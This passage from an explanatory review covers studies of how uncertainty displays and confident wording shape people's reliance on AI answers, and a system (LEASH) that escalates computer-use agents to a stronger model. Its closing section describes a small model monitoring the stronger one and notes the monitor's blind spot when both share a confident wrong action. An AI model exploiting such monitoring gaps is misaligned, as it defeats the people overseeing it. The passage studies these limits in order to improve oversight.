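| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Highlighting words made people more likely to agree with the AI, although a warning should do the opposite. They agreed with 89% of right answers, compared with 83% without a display, and with 57% of wrong answers, compared with 52%. Since half of the AI's responses were wrong, the two increases nearly cancelled out and accuracy did not improve. None of the differences in accuracy between the displays was statistically significant.

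Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the highlighting reassures people about the rest of the text. If a model assigns high confidence to a false statement, few words in it turn red, and the reader may therefore think the statement is reliable. Some participants said that the highlighting showed them where to check, while others called it "visual noise".

A diagram with a score for each step did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it led them to check outside sources less often. They clicked a link on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when no scores were shown, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Their average confidence in their own answers was also lower, at 3.96 on a five-point scale instead of 4.25. A single score for the whole response lowered this average to 4.09 but did not significantly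 change how often people agreed with the AI or checked outside sources.

More checking might not have helped much either. One participant reported carefully verifying the responses and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the scores in the other two displays came from percentages that the model stated. The diagram also split the response into separate arguments. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of the level of detail. The researchers did not calibrate the scores or select them for quality, because they wanted to reproduce what current systems might show. A display cannot help people reject wrong answers if its uncertainty scores are no higher for those answers than for correct ones.

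Better uncertainty scores may have more effect on readers. In 2024, Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about a thousand graded answers to improve their uncertainty estimates. In a user study, they found that these estimates influenced how people used a model's answers. A score must influence readers to be useful, but readers who respond to scores will also respond to wrong ones.

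### Confident wording in different languages

Many readers never see a confidence score, so they judge an AI's confidence by phrases such as "I think" or "it's definitely". In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how well such phrases match the AI's accuracy and how people respond to them.

In one study, researchers prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to answer multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and to include an expression of confidence in each answer. Human annotators, or classifiers trained on their labels, sorted the expressions into weak, moderate and strong, where strong meant near certainty. Averaged over the languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one.

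To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions in English and in their other language, each followed by only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. They never saw the AI's answer, so they had to decide based on the question and the wording rather than on how plausible the answer looked.

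Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of over-reliance by multiplying two rates:

risk = P(answer wrong | strong wording) × P(person relies | strong wording)

| GPT-4o, strong wording | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Person relies on it | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

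Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That is reasonable when they see only the wording, but a reader who sees the full answer may notice some errors. The two rates also come from different sets of questions. The resulting risk applies only to strongly worded answers, so it does not measure how often an average user would be misled.

In Japanese, GPT-4o used weak expressions 59% of the time. The extra hedging does not necessarily make its answers safer, because the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is more common in everyday Japanese and so is less of a warning. A developer who adjusted a model's wording using only English-speaking readers could therefore misjudge how Japanese readers would respond.

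Rathi and colleagues asked the models for these expressions of confidence because earlier research had found that models rarely include them unprompted. That research also found that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, so leaving out any mention of confidence also affects how much people rely on an answer.

### Escalating to a stronger model

A system can also send uncertain cases to a stronger AI model instead of a person. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and choosing what to click or type. A small open model starts each task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 takes over if the small model seems likely to fail.

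Wang and colleagues first had the small model attempt a set of reference tasks alone and recorded its activations, labelled by whether the attempt succeeded. For a new activation h, the uncertainty score is

u(h) = (distance from past successes)² − (distance from past failures)²

The distance accounts for how the activations usually vary. If the squared distance is 9 from the successes and 4 from the failures, the score is 5, so the new case looks more like a failure. The system computes one score from the task description and the first screen, then another after every action. Once a score passes its threshold, Opus keeps control until the task ends.

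The table shows the results on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model. In the random version, the system escalated the same share of tasks but chose them by chance.

| System | Tasks escalated | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 0% | 37.4% | not reported |
| Random escalation | 64% | 61.7% | $0.38 |
| LEASH | 64% | 73.7% | $0.41 |
| Opus on every task | 100% | 72.9% | $0.51 |

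LEASH matched Opus at 19% lower cost. Its 0.8-point lead amounts to two of the 262 tasks. With the other three small models, the system cost less than Opus but succeeded 3 to 7 points less often.

The uncertainty scores were only moderately good. For Qwen, the score at the start of a task had an AUROC of 0.77. Wang and colleagues reported scores after each action for two models, with AUROCs of about 0.61 and 0.58. Escalation could still produce a large gain because Opus was much better than the small model, and a stronger recipient makes routing less dependent on a good score. Even random escalation raised success by 24 points, whereas sending random sentences to people in the Google DeepMind study would have lowered accuracy.

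The recipient does have to be stronger on the cases it receives, which price and reputation don't guarantee, as Ding found with GPT-4.1.

The stronger model, Opus, also needs oversight after it takes over, and LEASH gives part of this job to the small model. Every three steps, the small model reads what Opus has done and proposes its own next action, and the system computes an uncertainty score from the small model's activations. If the score is high, the system discards Opus's planned action and asks Opus to reconsider with more reasoning. The system succeeded on 73.7% of the tasks with this monitoring and 67.9% without it.

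The monitor intervened on 31 tasks. The system completed 20 of them, compared with 15 in the run without monitoring. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of the interventions. The method also assumes that Opus tends to struggle where the small model is uncertain. If both models were confident in the same wrong action, the score would stay low and Opus would carry it out.
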